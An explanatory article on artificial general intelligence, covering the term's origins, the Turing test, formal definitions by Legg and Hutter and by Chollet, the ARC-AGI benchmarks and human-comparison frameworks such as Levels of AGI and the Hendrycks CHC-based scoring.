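# Artificial general intelligence: what it means, what "AI-complete" problems are, and whether AGI is possible or desirable

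## What is artificial general intelligence, and where did the term come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the idea of a machine whose abilities are at least as broad as a human's. Most people who use the term would accept that definition, but they disagree about which abilities count, how well the machine must perform, and whether such a machine already exists. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that in his personal view AGI was here. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said the same. The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man defined the term.

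### Narrow and general systems

People usually contrast AGI with narrow AI, meaning a system for one task or a small family of tasks. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It could do nothing except play chess. Its engineers had designed both the hardware and the software for chess, so they would have had to start again to make it play draughts.

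Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor with early access to GPT-6 Astra, used the model to create a web page with a walk-through Library of Alexandria, set around 250 BC, that includes readable scrolls and a choice between rival historical accounts of the library's decline. The Chinese site Huxiu points out in *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) that the job combined programming, historical research, design and storytelling, which different people would normally do. Mollick offered it as a bit of fun, and one showpiece from an early tester is little evidence of reliability, but it does show the model doing a task that OpenAI did not build it specifically to do.

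Astra, which Mollick used as an agent, is a large language model (LLM). An LLM is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that turns an input into an output. Engineers first train it to predict the next word in a vast body of text, and then usually train it further to answer questions, reason and act. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues in Musser's article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that predicting words is a broader task than playing chess. To predict text well, a network has to learn grammar and a good deal about the world (predicting the word after "the capital of Australia is" takes some geography), and people can then ask it to do things that nobody trained it to do. In *Winter Garden*, the writer Robin Sloan similarly contrasts LLMs with earlier landmark models, each of which did only one thing, however well.

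An AI agent is a model running in a loop with tools. The model writes a step, such as a web search or a piece of code. The software around it carries out the step and returns the result as text, which the model reads before writing the next step. The loop continues until the model finishes the job or gives up.

Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Some benchmarks are human exams, such as the bar exam for lawyers. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objects in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that such exams cannot distinguish a system that has learned flexibly from one that repeats its training data. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark for agents, is designed to avoid this problem by placing the agent in unfamiliar environments without instructions,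 so it has to discover both the goal and how to reach it.

### From the imitation game to "AI" in the narrow sense

The ambition is about half a century older than the term. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" He argued that answering it from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would amount to taking an opinion poll, which he thought absurd, so he proposed replacing the question with a game.

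The original version of the Turing test has three players: a man, a woman, and an interrogator in another room who knows the other two only as X and Y. The interrogator questions both, receives typed answers so that their voices don't reveal who they are, and must then say which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to cause a mistake, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. Later in the paper, a man also replaces the woman. In the version most people know today, a judge converses in writing with a human and a machine and has to say which is which.

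Besides hiding the voice, writing separates intellectual from physical capacities, and Turing saw no point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial skin. Question and answer also lets the interrogator bring in almost any field of human activity. In Turing's specimen exchange, the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, then for the sum of two five-digit numbers, then for a move in a chess endgame. The witness declines the sonnet, pleading a lack of talent, and spends half a minute on the sum before getting it wrong by a hundred, an error that could help a machine pass as a person. The game is an ancestor of AGI because the interrogator can change the subject this freely, whereas the chess computer Deep Blue could have handled only the last of the three requests.

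Turing also saw that a machine might think in a way quite unlike ours and fail the test for that reason, just as a man pretending to be a calculator would give himself away by slow arithmetic. He called this objection very strong, and answered only that it need not trouble us if a machine does play the game well. That seems right, but it means the test is informative mainly when a machine passes, since one that fails may only be a poor mimic.

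Turing also predicted in the paper that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (roughly 125 megabytes) would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. People have often treated the 70 per cent figure as the pass mark, though Turing offered it as a prediction. LLMs have since passed versions of the test.

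Artificial intelligence got its name from a funding proposal. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for funding for ten men to study the subject for two months at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. They conjectured that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines that would use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves, and they expected a significant advance on at least one of these within the summer. They worried less about slow computers than about their own inability to write programs that made full use of the computers they had. They did not define intelligence, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks remarks on how quickly people adopted the phrase "artificial intelligence"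 without a formal definition.

"AI" originally meant something close to what people now call AGI. As late as 1970, Marvin Minsky, one of the four proposers, predicted that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. But according to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, researchers made much greater progress on specific tasks, such as playing chess, medical diagnosis and forecasting. People began to use "AI" for these narrower systems, and Huxiu says that by about 2000 the term covered spam filters and the voice guides in shopping centres. Meanwhile, the original aim had become slightly disreputable. Ben Goertzel, a researcher who still pursued it, told Musser that in the 1990s people considered anyone who talked about building real thinking machines "a nutcase".

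### One term, two inventions

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland, though hardly anyone noticed the phrase. *Nanotechnology and International Security* argued that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could destabilise relations between armed states, because a country that no longer depended on human workers and soldiers could rearm very quickly. Gubrud used the term for the kind of AI that would make this possible. Under the paper's definition, such a system is at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, and it can learn general knowledge and reason with it. It could also take the place of a human mind in practically any industrial or military operation, from running a mine to planning a battle.

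The term was invented a second time as a book title. In about 2002, Goertzel and a colleague, Cassio Pennachin, were editing a collection of papers on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel considered too provocative because narrow AI is real AI too, as he explained in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011), he emailed friends for suggestions and chose one from Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Goertzel did not love it, but liked the alternatives less. In the book, *Artificial general intelligence* (2007), Goertzel and Pennachin presented AGI as the name of a field, which they distinguished from ordinary AI research by its explicit aim of engineering general intelligence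 in the short term. A few years after they chose the title, Gubrud said in an online discussion that he had already used the phrase, and the others confirmed that he had.

The term had slightly different meanings each time it was invented. Gubrud defined AGI by the human labour it could replace. Goertzel's definition, which Sun (2025) quotes in *agi (disambiguation)*, includes a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to learn to solve problems the system did not know about when it was created. A machine with no self-understanding could meet Gubrud's definition if it could do human work such as running a mine, but it would not meet Goertzel's.

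Some researchers disliked the new term from the start. Joanna Bryson, now a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, was working in AI at the time and considered it pejorative. In Bryson's view, it split the field into people doing meaningful work and people wasting their time on limited problems, even though many of those problems, including games, later helped advance machine intelligence. Bryson was at least partly right, since Legg's own company became famous for a program that played the board game Go.

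Goertzel has misgivings about the term too, especially the word "general", because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, concludes from a similar observation that general intelligence does not exist in machines or in people. Gopnik also notes that different abilities can work against each other, as in young children, who learn fast and flexibly but are poor long-term planners. This is a good argument against unlimited generality, but a much weaker one against Goertzel's position that some systems are more general than others.

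### Strong AI, consciousness and superintelligence

In 2002, the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using an older phrase, "strong AI", for roughly what Goertzel had in mind. Goertzel and Pennachin rejected the phrase because its opposite, "weak AI", is an odd description of Deep Blue, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for the thesis that a computer with the right program really has a mind and understands. The philosopher John Searle named that thesis in order to attack it. Both senses are still in use. Kurzweil's concerns what a machine can do, so a machine could be strong in that sense whether or not Searle was right.

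Most definitions of AGI likewise concern ability, not consciousness, which is the having of experiences. Gubrud stated explicitly that such systems need not be "conscious" or have any other quality that their work does not require. Consciousness does not imply general intelligence either, since a mouse presumably has experiences and nobody would call it a general intelligence. People nonetheless conflate the two ideas in everyday speech. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now use "AGI" to mean a machine that is conscious or has a soul, or to mean superintelligence.

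Superintelligence is AI that would "greatly exceed the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's wording, which Sun quotes. Musser distinguishes the breadth of a system's abilities from their level. A pocket calculator is superhuman but extremely narrow, while the first LLMs were general but could barely string sentences together. AGI in the original sense needs breadth at about the human level, and superintelligence needs breadth at a level far above it. Goertzel and the other pioneers fully expected AGI to lead to superintelligence, because they saw nothing special about the human level that would make progress stop there.

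Recent changes in official American usage have made these terms harder to follow. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order covers official documents and communications (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). Some agencies were still writing "AI" in December (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). In federal documents written after the order, "SI" may therefore refer to any AI, including spam filters.

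### Three families of definition

Current definitions of AGI fall into three broad families. The first is based on learning ability. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described intelligence in 2008 as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, looks at how efficiently a system picks up new skills. The second is based on matching human cognition. Researchers list the mental abilities that people have and test a machine on each, as a team under Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety did in 2025 with ten domains from a psychological theory of human intelligence (Fortune, 2026). The third is based on economic work. The best-known example is in OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

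Definitions, even within the same family, also differ in how broad the machine's abilities must be, how good it must be, and whom it has to match. The main dispute about breadth is whether the machine must be able to act in the physical world. One popular test, often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to walk into a stranger's home and make coffee. Mitchell observes that common definitions dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. For quality, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale in 2023 that rises from "emerging" AGI, about as capable as an unskilled person, to "superhuman". The choice of person can matter as much as breadth or quality. Drafting contracts better than the typical adult, who has never drafted one, is much easier than drafting them better than a good commercial lawyer.

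## Can general intelligence be defined without comparing machines to humans?

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would work equally well for a human, a dog, a fly or a chatbot. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they informally defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then expressed each part of that definition mathematically. The resulting formula assigns a single number to any agent and makes no reference to people.

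### Universal intelligence

In this formula, an agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to them. At each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number indicating how well the agent is doing, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone repeatedly tosses two coins and the player guesses how many will land heads, keeping both coins after a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is always to guess one head, but an intelligent player will change strategy after noticing that the coins are biased. Almost any task can be described this way. Legg and Hutter use rewards instead of instructions because some agents, such as dogs, don't understand explanations.

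The formula is:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ (pi) is the agent, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ (upsilon) is its universal intelligence.
- $\mu$ (mu) is one environment. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1. It is an average, because the agent and the environment may both behave randomly.
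- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- $\sum$ means that we multiply weight by reward for each environment in $E$ and add up the results.

A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity, despite its length, because a very short program can print it by looping. A string of a trillion random digits has high complexity because the only way to print it is, in effect, to write out every digit.

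Legg and Hutter could not weight infinitely many environments equally, so they gave simpler ones more weight. They were following Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 will predict 10. A more complicated formula also fits those four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth, which would be wrong on an IQ test. With these weights, agents that expect simple patterns do better on average.

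The formula sensibly gives Deep Blue a low score. The machine would earn an excellent reward at chess, but chess is a single, fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue would do badly in nearly all the others. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very basic learner that records which actions have earned rewards after each observation, repeats the best one 90 per cent of the time and otherwise acts at random. The basic learner scores higher because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. Humans might not score especially well either. Much of the brain processes information from human senses, so Legg and Hutter wondered whether some learning algorithms might rival humans on this measure.

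### How the choice of language changes the ranking

Suppose only three environments exist. A specialist earns the full reward in the first and nothing in the others, while a generalist earns 0.6 in all three.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 0.25 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.6 |
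| **Weighted total** | | | **0.25** | **0.244** |

The specialist wins narrowly, despite being useless in two of the three environments, because A has more than half of the total weight. The full measure has a similar bias. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

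A more serious problem is that a program's length depends on the language we write it in, or in Legg and Hutter's terms, on the "reference machine" that runs it. Changing the language can therefore reverse the ranking of two unchanged agents. Suppose that in another language A takes 3 bits and B takes 2. The specialist's score falls to 0.125, while the generalist's stays at 0.244 because the generalist earns the same reward everywhere.

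Legg and Hutter knew that complexity depends on the language, but pointed out that switching languages changes it by at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for reasonable languages. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. Leike and Hutter (2015) later proved, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, there is some language (or reference machine) under which it scores as close to the maximum as we like.

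We can imagine an environment that gives normal rewards as long as the agent does nothing, and zero reward forever after it takes any other action. We then choose a language in which the program for this environment is extremely short, so that the environment gets nearly all the weight. An agent that does nothing will then appear highly intelligent. The same method can also lower an agent's score. Hutter designed AIXI, a theoretical agent, to get the highest possible score. It is optimal for the language used in its design, but Leike and Hutter show that it scores near the bottom under some other language.

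Leike and Hutter acknowledge that such contrived languages are unnatural, but nobody has managed to define a natural one. Allowing only languages that are easy to translate into some standard language would still require someone to choose the standard. The extreme cases may matter little in practice, since presumably nobody would choose such a language, but close contests like the one in the table have no objective winner. The definition avoids comparing machines with humans only by leaving us to judge which environments are simple.

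*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for giving simple environments more weight. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which following the razor gets the player killed. A questioner offers you twenty $10 notes, one at a time, and you get each note if you answer "Yes". Unknown to you, the questioner will shoot you if you answer "Yes" to the thirteenth. A sensible player keeps answering "Yes" and dies, while a dim one who hasn't noticed the pattern may survive. Legg and Hutter answer that intelligence means choosing what is likely to succeed given what you know. That seems right about the game, but how likely something is to succeed depends on what kinds of world we expect to meet, which is what the critics dispute.

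Even if everyone agreed on a language, nobody could compute the score. To find an environment's complexity, we would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those programs never stop running, and no general method can tell us which ones will eventually stop. We can therefore find a short description of an environment, but in general we cannot prove that it is the shortest. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, although they can check for only some patterns. A practical test could run an agent in a sample of environments and use a computable measure of complexity that also accounts for running time. Legg and Veness (2011) set out to build such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

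### Chollet's definition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. He rejected both a single absolute scale of intelligence and measuring performance alone.

Chollet objects to measuring skill because developers can increase it without making a system more intelligent, either by building in knowledge or by adding training data. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, beat top human players after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could handle only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters out of more than 100, and when OpenAI let the public play against it, people well below champion level found reliable ways to beat it within days. In principle, a developer could even store a good response to each of a dense sample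 of all the situations in a game, producing a table that would play superbly but be useless for anything else.

Legg and Hutter would also give such a table a low score, but only because it is narrow. They say that an absurdly large table that succeeded in a wide range of environments would count as intelligent, since they care what an agent can do and not how it does it. For Chollet, the intelligence would belong to whoever or whatever filled in the table.

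Chollet's full formula is long, but each task contributes roughly this much:

$$\text{value of the task}\times\frac{\text{skill}\times\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}$$

The system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks. Priors are the share of the solution that the system contained at the start. Experience is the relevant new information it received during practice, so pointless repetition doesn't count. Generalisation difficulty measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far a good solution to the real task differs from the simplest one that worked during practice, allowing for what the system contained at the start. If the practice solution works unchanged on the real task, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the intelligence score.

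Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, both starting with priors of 0.1. The first needed 0.4 units of experience, so its fraction, leaving skill aside, is 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 1. The second needed 0.9 units, so its fraction is 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5. By this measure the first system is twice as intelligent on this task, although they would score equally on a test of final skill alone. These quantities rest on Kolmogorov complexity, so in practice we can only approximate them too.

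The formula doesn't mention humans, but someone has to choose the tasks and decide how valuable each one is. Chollet argues that human tasks are the only range we can approach meaningfully at present, and concludes that a human frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary". On this view, using a definition to measure anything requires reference to humans, even if the definition itself doesn't mention them.

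### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet created a set of 1,000 puzzles based on this definition, called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) and now known as ARC-AGI-1. A puzzle typically shows three pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the second grid is the first one after a change, such as completing a symmetrical pattern or extending a diagonal line until it bounces off an obstacle. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right within three attempts.

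The design follows from the definition. Every puzzle is different, and 200 of them are private, so that developers can't prepare for them. Each puzzle comes with only a few examples, which limits the solver's experience. To control for priors, Chollet avoided language and used only knowledge that, according to one theory in developmental psychology, people are born with. This includes the ideas that objects persist and that agents pursue goals, as well as small numbers and basic geometry. Three people with high IQs tried the puzzles, and each puzzle was solved by at least one of them.

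ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, keeps the format but has more complex puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. Researchers can also count how many actions the agent needs.

Scores on both tests have risen extremely fast. On ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's o3 model scored 3% (Chollet and co-authors, *ARC-AGI-2*, May 2025), and the best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 public competition reached 24% (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). A year later, the winning entry scored 91.25% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026), and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in *Results*, a table kept by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, leading models scored below 1% (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). About half a year later, in early September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%.

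The two figures come from different harnesses, the software around a model that controls what it sees and remembers. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the other harness, an adapter for OpenAI's models, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the adapter, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November. OpenAI had noticed the effect with an earlier model, which it described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

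The higher scores are legitimate because the adapter lets the model keep its own earlier reasoning, much as a person playing the game would remember their earlier thoughts. The run that scored 99.9% with the adapter cost $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the other run. The standard harness is still useful for comparing models from different companies on equal terms, but the gap shows that an ARC-AGI-3 score describes a model together with its software.

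A more important result for Chollet's definition is that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. This is direct evidence of efficient learning within the game, but weaker evidence of efficiency overall, because the action count leaves out what the model learned in training. Chollet's original paper advised against using such a test on systems with more prior knowledge than it assumes, and an LLM has far more. The percentages also don't show large differences in cost. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

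*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a different worry, that the tests may measure aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle and not general intelligence. The move from grids to games partly answers this, but both are small, self-contained and easy to score. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that ARC Prize itself is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

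### No free lunch

Both definitions need someone to choose the tasks or their weights, and the reason is mathematical. If three boxes each contain either a 0 or a 1, there are eight ways to fill them. You open the first two and have to guess what is in the third. Whatever you see, two of the eight ways remain possible, one with a 0 in the third box and one with a 1. If all eight are equally likely, you will be right half the time whether you study the first two boxes or ignore them.

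The no-free-lunch theorems generalise this result. In a 1997 version, David Wolpert and William Macready proved that any two optimisation algorithms perform equally well on average across all possible problems. A learner can beat chance only by making assumptions about the problems it will face, and those assumptions will hurt it on other problems.

Some critics concluded that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems don't apply to their measure, because it gives simple environments more weight than complex ones. Chollet similarly points out that the tasks we meet in a universe with stable physical laws are nothing like a uniform sample of all possible tasks. These replies succeed, because most of the problems in the uniform average have no pattern to learn, and failing to learn them is no great flaw in a learner. The theorems rule out a learner that is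 good at everything, but not one that is good wherever there are regularities of a familiar kind.

Majumdar (2026) goes further in *The Relativity of AGI*, arguing that "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning until we specify the family of tasks, how often each task comes up (the task distribution), how we score performance, and what resources the system may use, such as computing power, memory and time. In his central proof, a system does one task well and another badly, so it passes if only the first task ever comes up and fails if only the second does.

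Majumdar also argues that AGI is fragile because a tiny change in the mix of tasks can disqualify a system. Suppose we require success on 95% of tasks and a system fails on exactly 5%. If we replace 1% of the mix with a task it can't do, its failure rate rises to 5.95% and it no longer qualifies. The arithmetic is correct, but Majumdar overstates the result by saying that arbitrarily small changes are enough. To disqualify a system that failed on only 1% of tasks, we would have to change about 4% of the mix.

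By Rice's theorem, no program can correctly answer a non-trivial question about behaviour for every possible program. Majumdar infers that no procedure can reliably certify every system that is AGI and reject every one that isn't. But we can still gather good evidence about a particular system by testing it on a large sample of tasks.

Majumdar is right that a claim about AGI is incomplete without the tasks and resources, but ordinary uses of the term can still be meaningful. People call a car fast without specifying the road, and others understand them well enough. Those who talk about AGI usually have in mind roughly the tasks that people do. Majumdar objects that people differ too much in culture, education and access to tools to provide a fixed baseline. This is a real difficulty, but we can reduce it by stating which people and abilities we mean, as definitions based on human abilities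 try to do.

### Are humans general?

If we do choose human tasks, we can still ask whether their range is general. Chollet thinks it is only in a limited sense, and compares the mind with the body. A fit person can run, swim and climb mountains, which is far more than evolution prepared us for, but can't survive on Venus or in most of the universe. The mind has similar limits. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map, but when researchers asked for the longest route, people did worse than a very simple rule.

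Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks at New York University, goes further. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-authored, argues that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way. Its main example is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who is good only by human standards, since an ordinary computer can now play far better. LeCun and his colleagues believe we feel general because we can't perceive our own blind spots.

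Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", or SAI. An SAI could adapt to outperform humans at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills, which makes the proposal similar to Chollet's, though they reject human performance as the benchmark. They also expect specialized systems to outperform general ones. In their view, a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry is unlikely to do either as well as a system built for that task.

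The proposal still relies on comparison with humans more than they suggest. The first half of the definition concerns tasks that humans can do, and the second half depends on what is useful, which they don't define. Later results also count against some of their technical case. They argue that LLM errors build up as the output gets longer, which makes long interactions brittle. However, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had finished the long video game Pokémon FireRed by July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra achieved a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 less than two months later.

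Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had already responded to LeCun's public claim about humans in December 2025. He wrote on X that brains are "extremely general" and that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk agreed. No finite system can be best at everything, but in their view a brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

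Goldfeder and colleagues reply that even if brains are general in this idealised sense, real people lack the time and memory to handle more than a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They are right that the idealisation ignores the limits that matter in practice. It also sets a low bar, since a 1980s home computer with unlimited memory could run any program, and nobody thinks of it as intelligent. Hassabis's case therefore depends on the claim that brains can learn, for which the evidence is fairly good. People learn chess, algebra and the piano, although evolution did not prepare them for any of these.

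The tiny fraction is weaker evidence than it sounds because it includes the patternless problems from the no-free-lunch theorems, which no learner could master. Carlsen's defeats are better evidence, since chess has structure and people still play it badly by a computer's standards. But the defeats show a limit on how well people perform, while Hassabis's claim was about how many different things people can learn.

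## What would it take to match a human across all mental abilities?

Researchers at Google DeepMind in 2023 and a group led by Dan Hendrycks in 2025 each tried to specify in detail which humans a machine must match, in which abilities and how well. The two teams chose very different people for the comparison.

### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, examined nine earlier ideas of AGI, from the Turing test to OpenAI's charter, and drew six principles from them. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, so consciousness is irrelevant. It should cover both the range of tasks and how well the system performs them. The tasks should be mental, not physical, and include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. They should also resemble things that people value in real life, even if those are harder to score. Demonstrating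 an ability should be enough, without deployment, because laws or public opinion might keep a capable system out of use. A definition should also mark stages along the way instead of a single endpoint.

Their framework, "Levels of AGI", rates performance and generality separately:

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
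| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. A general system must reach a level on most mental tasks to be rated at that level. The chatbots of September 2023 could write short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but they were at the Emerging level for most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. Morris and colleagues therefore classed them as "Emerging AGI". They thought that "Competent AGI" came closest to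 most earlier definitions of AGI, and that the definition in OpenAI's charter was nearer to Exceptional.

They declined to say how many tasks count as "most", except that the share would probably be very high but below 100%, since people are inconsistent too. They also didn't propose a set of tasks. As a result, one can show that a system falls short by finding things that people can typically do and it can't, but there is no agreed point at which a system has passed.

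The Competent level is also more demanding than it sounds, because no human matches the median practitioner in every field at once. A system would have to translate as well as the median translator, program as well as the median programmer and do accounts as well as the median accountant.

### The well-educated adult

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, avoided this by comparing the machine with one imaginary person. To count as AGI, a system must be at least as versatile and proficient in mental tasks as a well-educated adult. They state explicitly that it need not match the combined knowledge of all such adults.

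To decide which abilities this person has, they turned to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. It grew out of more than a century of research in which psychologists gave people many mental tests and looked for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. The theory arranges abilities in three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as scanning a picture quickly for a detail. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as memory and visual processing, and the top layer is general intelligence. Nearly all the major IQ tests that psychologists give one to one now follow this theory, explicitly or implicitly.

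Hendrycks and colleagues adapted it into ten domains worth 10 percentage points each, so that a score of 100% means AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
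| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each domain contains several narrower tests. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction is worth 4 points, deduction 2, working out what other people know or believe 2, and planning and adaptation 1 each. In one sample question, Mary picks up a sealed can of crisps that has gone mouldy inside, and the model has to say whether she is likely to know about the mould. GPT-5 lost half the points for induction and the single point for adaptation. In the adaptation test, the solver has to discover an unstated sorting rule by trying answers and being told whether they are right.

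GPT-5's weakest domain was long-term memory storage, the ability to keep new information from recent experience. Both models scored zero on it. A typical question is what the user and the model discussed yesterday. The models also lost points on retrieval because they made things up. One sample question is what strategy won Napoleon's South African campaign, and a good answer points out that there was no such campaign.

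Hendrycks and colleagues published descriptions of tasks, with examples, instead of a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a model by hand using the best tests available at the time, which makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers. But two careful graders may reach different totals. The standard is higher than "well-educated" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a perfect score represents someone who has mastered every area tested, and many graduates have forgotten calculus or can't keep a steady rhythm.

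These scores are from October 2025. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. At least one score is probably out of date, because the reasoning domain includes abstract puzzles like those in the ARC-AGI tests, on which later models have scored above 95%. Those puzzles don't test whether a model remembers last week's conversation, so we can learn little from them about the area where GPT-5 scored worst.

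### Averages and weakest links

A total score can hide a serious weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90% while storing no long-term memories, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total.

Suppose a system gets full marks in eight domains and zero in the other two. Its ordinary average is 80%. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is zero because a single zero makes the product zero. The harmonic mean is the reciprocal of the average of the scores' reciprocals, and it is lower than the geometric mean for any uneven set of scores above zero.

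| Scores in the ten domains | Average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Eight at 100%, two at 10% | 82% | 63% | 36% | 10% |
| Eight at 100%, two at 0% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

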